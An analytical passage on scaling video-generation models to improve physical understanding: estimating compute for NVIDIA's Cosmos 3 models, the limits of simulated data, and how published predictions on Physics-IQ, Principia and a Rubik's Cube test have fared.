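Simulated data can teach a model only the physics that the simulator gets right, and adding more of this data may not help for long. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite*, nearly all the improvement came from the first 200,000 generated examples, although the model's size stayed fixed. Developers who use simulation are also choosing a different kind of data, so their success would not show that collecting more ordinary video is enough.

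### How much compute is left

NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 Nano on 31.05 trillion tokens and the larger Cosmos 3 Super on 17.86 trillion. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter per token. Cosmos 3 has separate parameters for understanding and generation, so a generated token uses only about half the total, or 8 billion parameters in Nano and 32 billion in Super:

- Nano: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (31.05 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 17,000 PF-days
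- Super: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (17.86 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 40,000 PF-days

These rough estimates cover only the main training run and leave out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which could multiply the totals for long clips. Even so, Super used about 2,000 times as much compute as Besnier and colleagues' largest driving model.

A run a hundred times larger than Super's would take about 4 million PF-days. Guo and colleagues assumed that one Nvidia H100 processor delivers about half a PF-day per day. At that rate, 100,000 of them would need about 11 weeks, or longer if the omitted compute is included. The largest AI companies have clusters of this size, so hardware alone doesn't rule out two more tenfold increases. But a company might not devote that much compute to video, given that OpenAI closed the Sora app while it was short of compute.

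If the driving law applied to such a model, a hundredfold increase in compute would roughly halve the reducible loss. Halving it would probably also take much more varied video, because the controlled studies found that larger models need more training data to reach their potential. There is no reliable way to convert the lower loss into a Physics-IQ score.

### Predictions and how they turned out

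In early 2025, Motamed and colleagues expected a later version of Sora to score substantially higher if it kept the camera still as instructed. Sora 2 scored 42.8 that October, consistent with their expectation, although the later drop showed that the gain could easily disappear. Sampling more videos also improved results, as they had suggested it might.

They also predicted, more broadly, that physical understanding would keep improving as models trained on larger and more diverse video collections. Scores did rise in 2025, but the published comparisons don't show how much of that came from the data. The prediction also had no deadline or target score, so a year of slow progress can't refute it. The same is true of Yu Kaicheng's prediction that scaling will bring a sudden leap in physical AI.

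On the sceptical side, Thozhiyoor and colleagues expect that closing the gap on Principia will probably require new training signals or changes to the network's design. This prediction has no deadline either, but it is easier to test. It would be wrong if a larger model, trained in the usual way on ordinary video, scored close to 1 on all eight kinds of motion. A high score from a model trained on simulated pairs of blocks wouldn't count against it.

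The most precise forecast, for the Rubik's Cube test, is also one of those that would take the least compute to check. The more optimistic of Guo and colleagues' two curves predicts 98 percent accuracy at about 24 PF-days, less than a thousandth of the compute estimated for Cosmos 3 Super. A well-tuned run of that size would show which curve is more accurate.
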